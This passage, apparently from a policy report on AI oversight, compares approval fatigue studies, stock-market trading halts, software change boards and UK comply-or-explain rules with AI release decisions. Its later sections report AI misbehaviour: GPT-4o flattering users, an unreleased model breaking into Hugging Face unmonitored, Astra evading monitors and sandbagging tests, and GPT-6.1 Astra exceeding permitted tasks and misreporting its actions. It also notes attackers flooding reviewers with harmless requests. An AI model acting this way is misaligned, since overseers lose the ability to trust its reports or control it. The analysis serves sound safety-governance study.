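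The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, and one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". This somewhat supports Claude Code's rule of returning to manual approval after several blocked actions. The interviews did not show how long such alertness lasts.

A better display doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that works in a web browser. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts had a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

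The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. People found the most errors with a specification, which listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A company's reviewers could make the same mistake with a well-written safety case, so they should compare the result with the requirements before reading how the team reached it.

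In the third study, a new display built on these findings helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too small a change to mean much with 12 participants. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than users of the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that judged its review process by speed and reviewers' confidence would consider the new display a success, even though about as many errors got through.

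People who approve updates at an AI company know the system better than these participants and usually have more than an hour, but the changes they assess are harder to check than the price of an aquarium pass. The experiments are closer to supervising an agent than to deciding on a release as a committee.

### Whether more approvals make people worse at them

None of these studies varied the number of approvals to test whether people got worse as it rose. Anthropic's test comes closest, since testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session refused it less often than those who saw it early. But people who reach 50 requests in a session may already work faster or less carefully than others, which could explain the difference. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see many or few requests.

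Companies that sell agents already treat this decline as a fact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes submissions to a US government consultation in which Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argued for sending people only the actions with a large effect or an uncertain outcome. All three companies' products would be more convenient with fewer approvals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment. According to the same report, Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue, for example by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one.

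If reviewers do tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer. A simpler calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Share of these the reviewer refuses | Dangerous actions stopped |
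|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |

Sending every action to the reviewer would be safer only if the reviewer still refused at least 64% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has measured how quickly real reviewers tire, so a company would have to find the best number to send by occasionally inserting harmless test actions that look dangerous and recording how often reviewers refuse them.

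### Why there is no test of the whole arrangement

No experiment appears to have tested pause triggers, severity classes and adopt-or-explain duties together. Participants in these studies made low-stakes decisions, mostly alone and many times over. None of the studies examined a company deciding whether to accept an expensive pause while its rivals carried on.

The three rules could also interfere with each other, and experiments that test each rule separately would miss this. If a severe class required a written explanation, staff might grade incidents lower to avoid writing one. A pause trigger that fired often would produce more recommendations, and people might answer each one with less care. Researchers could look for such effects with a design like that of the antibiotic trial, which gave some practices several measures at once.

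Adopt-or-explain duties apply often enough to test. Suppose a duty reduced unjustified refusals from 13% of recommendations to 5%, about the difference between the control and justification groups at the end of the antibiotic trial. An experiment would need roughly 205 recommendations with the duty and 205 without it for an 80% chance of detecting that change. METR made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so about 24 reviews of that size would be enough if a company answered each recommendation independently. Its answers would probably be related, which would raise the number of reviews needed.

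Pauses are too rare for this approach. Even if all twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks paused training twice a year, they would take about 17 years to produce 410 cases.

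## Records from stock markets, software teams and listed companies

Pauses at AI companies are too rare to test by experiment, but stock exchanges have had rules for automatic pauses since 1988. Software teams have worked with and without approval boards for almost as long, and British listed companies have explained departures from a published code since the early 1990s.

### Trading halts in the United States

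American exchanges stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The SEC, which regulates US markets, approved these thresholds:

| Fall in the index | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

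Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after a halt at 7% the market stays open until the index is down 13%. Normal trading ends at 4 p.m., so a late halt would leave little time to reopen.

The exchanges needed several attempts to find these numbers. After the crash of October 1987, they first set thresholds in points on the Dow Jones index, according to a later SEC release. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the index. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that a fall of only about 4.5% halted the market. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. IEX's *Price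 Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers, Part 1* (2020), a blog post from an exchange, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. The exchanges later lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

A pause trigger set in dollars or numbers of complaints would likewise go out of date as a company grew. The retailer's hourly trigger avoids this because it uses a multiple of the recent average.

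The market-wide halt was not triggered between October 1997 and March 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. As the coronavirus spread, the 7% threshold triggered it on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, four times in eight trading days. Shocks come in clusters, but the usual calculation of false alarms treats each day as independent. A company that plans for one pause every few years should also be able to survive several in a fortnight.

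The halts didn't stop prices from falling. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%, though it never reached the second threshold. But halts are meant to let people trade on better information, whatever the resulting price. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, found that after trading resumed, returns on average became steadier, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper from the trading firm Optiver, also judges that the halts worked well, though it criticises the lack of coordinated rules before the market opens.

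Exchanges have an interest in showing that their own safeguards work. Comparing trading before and after a halt also gives only weak evidence, because halts follow the most volatile minutes of the day. Trading would often have calmed down anyway, and nobody can observe how the same morning would have gone without the halt.

### China's four days

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide trading halt with lower, more closely spaced thresholds. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. According to MIT Sloan, the 5% halt was triggered on two of the first four days. On the Monday, the fall reached 7% within about ten minutes of the market reopening. On the Thursday, it took about two minutes after reopening, and the market traded for roughly 15 minutes in the whole session. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

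Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, but the rule probably made the decline faster, because investors who cannot sell during a halt have a reason to sell just before it. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that traders who sell early for this reason can increase the price swings that a halt is supposed to calm.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models in more detail what happens as the market nears the threshold for a halt. Some investors in the model have bought shares with borrowed money. They can't reduce that risk during a halt, however bad the news, so they sell when a halt becomes likely. The more pessimistic investors who buy from them will pay only a low price. Near the threshold, prices become much more volatile and trading surges, which makes a halt even more likely. Economists call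 this the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions.

Fear of a trading halt could make one much more likely. Suppose the index is down 6%, trading halts at 7%, and the index moves at random with a typical hourly change of 1%. The chance of a halt within the hour is about 32%. If fear of the halt doubles the typical change to 2%, the chance rises to about 62%, even with no new information about any company.

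The case for halts rests on a different kind of rush, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares market falls of this kind to bank runs. A pause gives sellers time to find out whether their fear is justified. According to an earlier abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can make investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on how much of their trading spreads risk and how much is irrational speculation.

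March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, after prices had dropped overnight, so traders had little time to watch prices approach the threshold.

### Spacing, rushing and reopening

The American and Chinese rules differ most in the gap between the first and second thresholds, which is six percentage points in the United States and was two in China. Suppose trading resumes exactly at the first threshold on a very rough day, when the index typically moves 2% in an hour. Under the same random model, the chance of reaching the second threshold within an hour is about 32% with the Chinese gap and about 0.3% with the American one. Real prices make extreme moves more often than this model allows, but not often enough to eliminate the difference.

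A company with graded pause triggers should therefore check how much its readings vary just after a restart and set the second threshold well outside that range, so that this variation doesn't trigger a second pause soon after the first.

The retailer would have discovered this when it resumed payments. Customers ask for much less at night than in the afternoon, so the 20-hour pause would have left about $25,000 in requests waiting. If the agent paid them all at once, it would far exceed the hourly limit of about $7,500, and the payment program would stop it again. The retailer could instead release $4,000 of old requests an hour alongside the roughly $2,500 of new ones normal in a busy daytime hour, which would clear the queue in just over six hours.

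The New York Stock Exchange also had to fix its rules for reopening. On 18 March 2020, the day of the fourth halt, it filed a temporary rule giving it discretion to run an auction for shares that had not resumed trading by 3.30 p.m. after a market-wide halt (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*, 2020). The exchange had apparently not provided for this case during the previous 22 years without a halt. A company could find such gaps by rehearsing a pause and a restart once a quarter.

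Market halts end after a set time, and nobody has to show that anything has improved. That is reasonable when the problem is panic, which may pass in 15 minutes. Waiting does not fix a faulty update, so an AI company needs a restart condition based on evidence.

The magnet effect occurs only when people can see a threshold approaching and gain by acting before it is reached. The retailer's customers can't see its hourly total, so they have no reason to hurry. A product team at an AI company may know exactly how close its model is to the threshold. If the last test score was 8 and development stops at 10, the team has a reason to release now and test later. A software team with four minutes left in its error budget has a similar reason to release before the freeze.

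Hiding the threshold would remove this temptation, but it would also remove the reason to prepare safeguards early, which is the main argument for fixing a rule in advance. A company could instead publish the threshold and show the current readings only to the people who run the trigger. It could also remove the gain from rushing, for example by making every release wait for the next full test once a model's score passes 80% of the threshold.

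Another possible remedy is to base the halt on how volatile prices are instead of how low they are. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a mathematical study of halts, finds that this weakens the pull towards the threshold. The equivalent for AI would be a trigger on an unusually large jump between two tests. It would miss slow declines like the retailer's overnight losses, so it can only supplement a trigger on the level.

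People can also move their activity elsewhere. Subrahmanyam's model predicts that when a halt would stop trading in both a main market and a smaller one, traders move to the smaller market beforehand and make it more volatile. If an AI company pauses its newest model, staff may send the same work to an older model or a competitor's, possibly with weaker monitoring. The pause rule should therefore specify which work must stop as well as which model.

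The exchanges also agreed to review the halt rules whenever the market falls by 5%, according to the SEC's later release. The 22 years without a halt would have included several such falls, each of which could show how traders behave as the market nears the threshold. With little effort, AI companies could similarly review every reading that comes close to a pause trigger.

### Software changes with and without a board

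For years, DORA has asked software professionals whether failures rise when an organisation stops approving each change in advance. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found that outside boards slow delivery without making failures rarer. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Those who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

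*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by members of the same research group, is blunter about outside approval. It reports no correlation between such approval and the share of changes that fail, and calls it "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. One sentence in the 2019 report says the earlier research linked heavier approval to fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph says that research found no such link.

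*Accelerate* also compared ways of approving changes. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, and teams that sent every change to an outside body performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. This policy is the closest to sending only grave AI updates back for fresh approval, and the survey gives no reason to expect that doing so would slow a company much.

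*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses firms' own records rather than surveys, which depend on what people remember and choose to report. It covers more than a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019, of which 1.6% caused an incident. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer problems than firms with long release cycles, as DORA would predict. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the style of working that DORA studies, had slightly more failures. The FCA considered its sample too small for a firm conclusion about DevOps.

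The approval boards at these firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 68,000 major changes went ahead and caused 2,600 incidents, a failure rate of 3.8%.

These figures can't show that the boards were useless, because the records don't include what the rejected changes would have done. If the boards reviewed every major change and approved exactly 90%, they rejected about 7,600. Those rejections could have caught anywhere from none of the faulty changes, if no rejected change would have caused an incident, to roughly three quarters, if all of them would have. Boards that rejected nothing are easier to judge because they blocked no faulty changes, although the prospect of facing a board may have made teams prepare more carefully.

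### Why the correlation can't show cause

Firms send a change to the board because it is complicated, and complicated changes fail more often. The higher failure rate of major changes therefore reflects their complexity as well as any effect of the review, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes does not separate the two.

Comparing whole firms has the same weakness. The FCA found more failures at firms that relied heavily on old technology. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are equal numbers of old-technology and modern firms, the old-technology firms are more likely to keep an approval board, and a board prevents a third of failures at both kinds of firm.

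| | Failure rate without a board | Failure rate with a board | Firms that have a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Modern technology | 1.5% | 1% | 10% |

Across all firms with a board, 3.7% of changes would fail, compared with 1.95% at firms without one. A survey that did not separate the two groups would link boards to nearly twice the failure rate, even though every board in the example helped.

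Causation can also run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A firm that set up an approval board after a terrible year would appear in the next survey with both a board and a bad record.

DORA's figures also aren't directly comparable with the FCA's. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a short commentary, gives failure rates of under 15% of changes for the best performers and 46% to 60% for the worst. The FCA's average was 1.6%. British banks are unlikely to be ten times as reliable as the best software teams, so DORA and the FCA must be counting different things.

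Neither source found that boards reduce failures, although both had enough data to detect a large effect on ordinary software changes. A company that lets routine updates through without a board therefore probably loses little protection. Both sources are weak evidence about rare, severe failures, because a board that prevented one disaster every ten years would barely change the average.

DORA recommends that a colleague keep reviewing each change, with automatic tests and limits alongside. One such limit would block a change that raised computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague had approved it. This is already close to a standing permission with conditions. But it depends on reviewers having time to read the changes, and that time was running short at the company that He et al. studied.

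### What AI coding tools have changed

DORA's latest annual survey ran in June and July 2025. DORA's director, Harvey (2025), reports in *DORA 2025* that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often reduces stability. In the previous edition, teams that used more AI had delivered less. TechTarget quotes Harvey as unsurprised that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as amplifying the strengths of good organisations and the faults of struggling ones.

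In June 2026, DORA published another report on the financial return from AI coding tools. As @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) describes the report, testing and change approval become bottlenecks once developers write code much faster, so organisations should expand capacity for both in advance. DORA therefore now attributes slow approval partly to a shortage of capacity, which AI makes worse.

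Logs from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests, show a similar pattern. The company analysed about 28 million test and release runs from September 2025 and found 59% more activity than a year earlier (CircleCI, 2026). Most of the increase didn't reach users. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, the median team ran 15% more work on code still in development but 7% less on the main version. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and recovery from a failure took 72 minutes on average.

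Both companies sell help with this problem. A failed run also doesn't necessarily mean that a customer was harmed, because many runs fail when a test catches a fault in time. A falling success rate could mean worse code, stricter tests, or both. Based on these figures, a company with standing permissions could track the share of updates that tests reject, because a rise probably means that more faults are getting past the tests as well.

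### Thirty years of explanations

The British governance code provides the longest record of whether written reasons are informative. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 non-financial companies over the period 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations containing very little information. The researchers also questioned whether anyone was monitoring these companies effectively.

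For example, a company might keep its chairman for a tenth year although the code sets a limit of nine. It could explain that the board values his experience, but that would be true of almost any chairman. If it wrote instead that he will stay until the sale of a named division closes in March, a shareholder could check that in April.

In its 2023 review, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, found that some departures from it had no explanation and others were explained with stock phrases, as FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports. By 2025 more companies were giving clear explanations specific to their circumstances, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*. The latest review, from November 2026, found that the quality of explanations could still improve.

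That review covers 100 randomly selected companies. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives these shares:

| Review | Departed from at least one provision | Reported full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 72% |
| 2025 | 25% | 75% |
| 2026 | 39% | 61% |

Almost all the companies that departed from a provision named it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) also notes. Neither law firm reports what share of the explanations the FRC considered adequate. An adopt-or-explain duty depends on the quality of the reasons, which is harder to measure than whether a company named the provision.

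With samples of 100, chance could account for some of the rise. The 95% range for the change since 2025 is about 1 to 27 percentage points. The latest review is also the first under a revised code, so companies may have departed from provisions that had changed.

### What high compliance means

The FRC doubts that full compliance is always a good sign. Its March guidance (FRC, 2026) describes a culture in which investors, their advisers and companies are suspicious of any departure. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better, and their reports reveal little about how they are run. If that is right, the duty to explain has become close to a duty to comply.

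High compliance could also mean that the code is well designed, because a provision that suits nearly every company should produce very few departures. The code has about 40 provisions. If a company had a 1.2% chance of departing from each one, independently of the others, about 38% of companies would depart from at least one. The latest figure of 39% is therefore compatible with companies following almost 99% of the code on average.

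The two explanations predict different patterns of departure. If the code is sound and companies are honest, departures should be concentrated where the code fits badly. Smaller companies depart slightly more often and say they value the flexibility, which gives this some support. If companies comply out of fear, reassurance from the regulator should produce more departures. The FRC's guidance gave that reassurance in March 2026, during the reporting season, and departures rose. But the guidance came too late for some reports, and the revised code may also explain the rise.

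In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies departing from the code for good reasons performed better on average than others, and that following the code alone did not improve results. The companies that departed for good reasons may simply have had better managers, but the finding still suggests that at least some companies that complied would have done better to depart from the code and honestly explain why.

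A company with an adopt-or-explain duty would face the same ambiguity. If executives adopt 95% of an evaluator's recommendations, the advice may be excellent, the executives may dread having to explain a refusal, or the evaluator may have learned to recommend only what they will accept. The company could have a second expert rate a random sample without knowing which recommendations the executives adopted. If the expert rates a fifth of them as poor and the executives adopted nearly all of those, the executives are adopting advice to avoid explaining themselves.

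### Who enforces the rule

The three records come from very different arrangements for enforcement, and none matches that of an AI company.

| | Trading halt | Software approval | Governance code | AI company's own pause trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the rule | Exchanges, to every trader | Managers, to their own teams | The company, to itself | The company, to itself |
| Who can change it | Exchanges and the regulator, in public | Managers, in private | The FRC, in public | The company's leaders |
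| Whether rivals stop too | Yes | No | No, nothing stops | No |
| Who bears the harm if it fails | Mostly investors | Customers and the company | Mostly shareholders | Customers and the public |

Trading halts are the closest of these examples to a pause trigger, but they operate in conditions least like an AI company's. An exchange's computers stop everyone at the same moment, so no trader loses ground to a competitor by obeying, and no trader can decide to make an exception. An AI company that pauses alone can do both. The American halts are therefore better evidence for a pause that the law imposes on all leading developers than for a voluntary one. Even a mandatory pause can be abandoned, as happened in China, where the authority that made the trading-halt rule dropped it after four days because keeping it had become embarrassing.

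Software change approval is the closest comparison for routine AI updates. The people who approve a change work for the same company as those who want it, often under the same deadline, and a review board can operate for years without refusing anything. But most of the changes in those records were easy to reverse, so their low failure rates are weak evidence about the risk of releasing model weights, which can't be undone.

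Of these precedents, comply-or-explain is the most similar to a frontier safety framework, since in both the company judges itself and publishes the result. British shareholders can vote directors out over a poor explanation, and they have reason to, because bad governance costs them money. But an AI company's shareholders may gain from a launch that its safety team advised against, while much of the risk falls on people who own no shares. Three decades of shareholder pressure have not stopped British companies from using stock phrases in their explanations, so an AI company that explains only to its investors why it refused a recommendation will probably use them too.

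## Release decisions at AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after the release began because the new version flattered its users. The update had passed the company's routine checks. OpenAI and Anthropic later released several models with extra safeguards because they could not show the models were safe without them. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to launch within weeks. In every case the company wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and made the decision, so most of the evidence is the company's own account.

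### The update that flattered people

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scored each candidate version on sets of test questions, had in-house experts talk to it, ran safety tests and tried it with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, mainly to track progress.

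OpenAI's April update did well on the test questions, and the users who tried it liked it, but some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but no test in the release process measured it. The company launched the update based on the users' reactions and did not name who made the decision in its account.

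OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a fault that lasts a few days can reach many people.

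The trial with users was a weak check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from, and OpenAI looks at the same ratings in its user trials. A model that learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore do well in the trial because of the fault. A longer trial or a slower rollout would have produced more of the same misleading evidence.

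The experts' doubts did not depend on those ratings, but blocking every update that somebody doubts would block many good ones. Suppose that one update in 20 is bad, and that experts feel uneasy about 70% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only about a 16% chance of being bad. That chance is too low to justify cancelling the update, but high enough to justify a few days of testing for whatever bothered them.

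OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update either. The company had published a new version nine days earlier, which left out persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the framework the day after it was published. But restoring persuasion would probably not have helped, since a test of whether a model can change people's minds doesn't measure whether it agrees with them too readily.

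After the withdrawal, OpenAI made hallucination (inventing facts), deception, reliability and personality grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These changes cover the behaviour that the old rule missed, but they include no threshold for deception or sycophancy and no rule on whose doubts are enough to block a launch.

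The company also concluded that no launch is small. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. A severity class based on the developers' own estimate of the size of the change would have failed here. Treating any change to the training signals as serious would have worked better.

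### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Anthropic's May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4 concerned a danger that its rule did cover. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. The policy applied the "cannot rule out" standard to this threshold.

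In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, according to the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models, though it did not claim that the trial proved this. The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Anthropic released the model on 22 May with filters against help with such weapons and tighter security for its weights. It said it might relax these measures if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

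The rule therefore allowed a launch without waiting for a conclusive test. However, Anthropic had changed the rule eight days earlier so that ASL-3 security no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, because such theft is very hard to stop. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard on 22 May. A ban on applying rule changes to the release under discussion would have removed that doubt.

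OpenAI has used the same approach several times.

| Model | What the company had established | Consequence under its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold for weapons | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High ability in biology, but treated as High | Release with safeguards against misuse |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | Release with safeguards against misuse. Critics and OpenAI disputed whether internal use needed more |
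| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | More safeguards during development. A halt if the model is Critical and no standard exists |

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This approach avoids arguments about borderline test results.

Even when a model gets a cautious risk label, people can disagree about which safeguards it needs. In February, critics said that OpenAI had skipped some of the protections GPT-5.3-Codex needed (Nolan, 2026). A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI replied that this requirement applies only if the model can also work alone for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could.

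The disagreement comes from the framework's layout. In the table of thresholds, OpenAI includes long-range autonomy as a condition in the risks column, with the words "in conjunction with", but not in the next column, which lists the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading makes sense if each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it, while the critics' reading makes sense if the requirements are taken literally. OpenAI could have settled the matter before the release by repeating the condition in the safeguards column or deleting it from the risks column.

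### The July dispute over Critical

A similar argument about a more serious threshold began in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Several AI safety advocates told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level that requires a halt in development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The company did not answer the question but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

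The definition can be met in either of two ways, by exploiting unknown flaws in many systems or by carrying out novel attacks, and the dispute was about its exact wording. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, thought a plain reading covered the unreleased model because the model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws, but he acknowledged that the wording left room for doubt about severity. The other rows below give similar readings of other phrases.

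| Words in the definition | Reading that includes the model | Reading that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | A flaw counts however severe it is | The model must also exploit the worst kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Several defended systems along one route of attack | Many separate systems that society depends on |
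| "novel strategies" | A plan that no person supplied | A method new to security experts |

Both sets of readings are defensible, but only one calls for a halt. The definition also gives no number for "many". OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by listing, say, ten browsers, operating systems and server programs, and classifying a model as Critical once it takes full control of any three.

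It would also help to specify who must show what when a real event suggests that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI could leave its question unanswered in July because the framework did not require a public finding by a set date. A deadline of five working days would have required it to say whether the model was Critical, or that it could not rule this out.

OpenAI later gave some support to the critics' general worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's belief that a model was below a threshold was therefore weak evidence that it was, although underestimating a model doesn't make it Critical.

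### GPT-6 Astra's path to release

OpenAI was firmer about its next model, Astra, which it said had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal uses that did not meet the new requirements.

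OpenAI was less cautious at Critical, the level where a mistake would be worst, than it had been at High. When it could not rule out that a model had High ability, it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level. Doing the same at Critical could have meant halting Astra's development altogether. OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest. Its framework gives this choice some support, because a separate passage requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical and does not mention a halt.

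The framework was also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025, the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work. Two weeks later, the company classified Astra as Critical under the old text.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) gives the evidence for that classification. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have contained the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts,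 Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate attack, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

That is strong evidence of ability, but it comes from only one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary also drops the phrase about severity levels and replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". If OpenAI applied that looser version to Astra, critics could fairly ask whether the unreleased model would have met it in July.

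The timing also meant that the halt had little effect. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in the same announcement that said its safeguards were already sufficient for release, so the pause trigger and the restart condition were met at once. The rule may have worked well, because the company did the safety work during August, when the test results first pointed to danger. But it could also be that a company can hold back a classification until it would no longer delay a release. A log of when each piece of evidence arrived would help distinguish these explanations.

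OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with limits for most users. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing a program to show that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and a programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow. The restriction let OpenAI sell the model without offering everyone the ability that made it Critical.

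How well this works depends on how reliably the model refuses. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It adds other barriers, such as checking suspicious accounts and running programs that detect such requests, which lower the overall risk.

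The release also includes small pause triggers. A monitoring system checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and pauses a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action, but for customers who connect their own software, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. If false alarms are frequent, users may start approving flagged actions out of habit, as testers of Claude Code did.

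OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring at launch. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI argues that Astra is also less inclined to break rules. But a low test score is still weak evidence that Astra is below a threshold, because it could have underperformed deliberately.

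### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests. The model more often went beyond the task it had permission for without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. However, it was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks.

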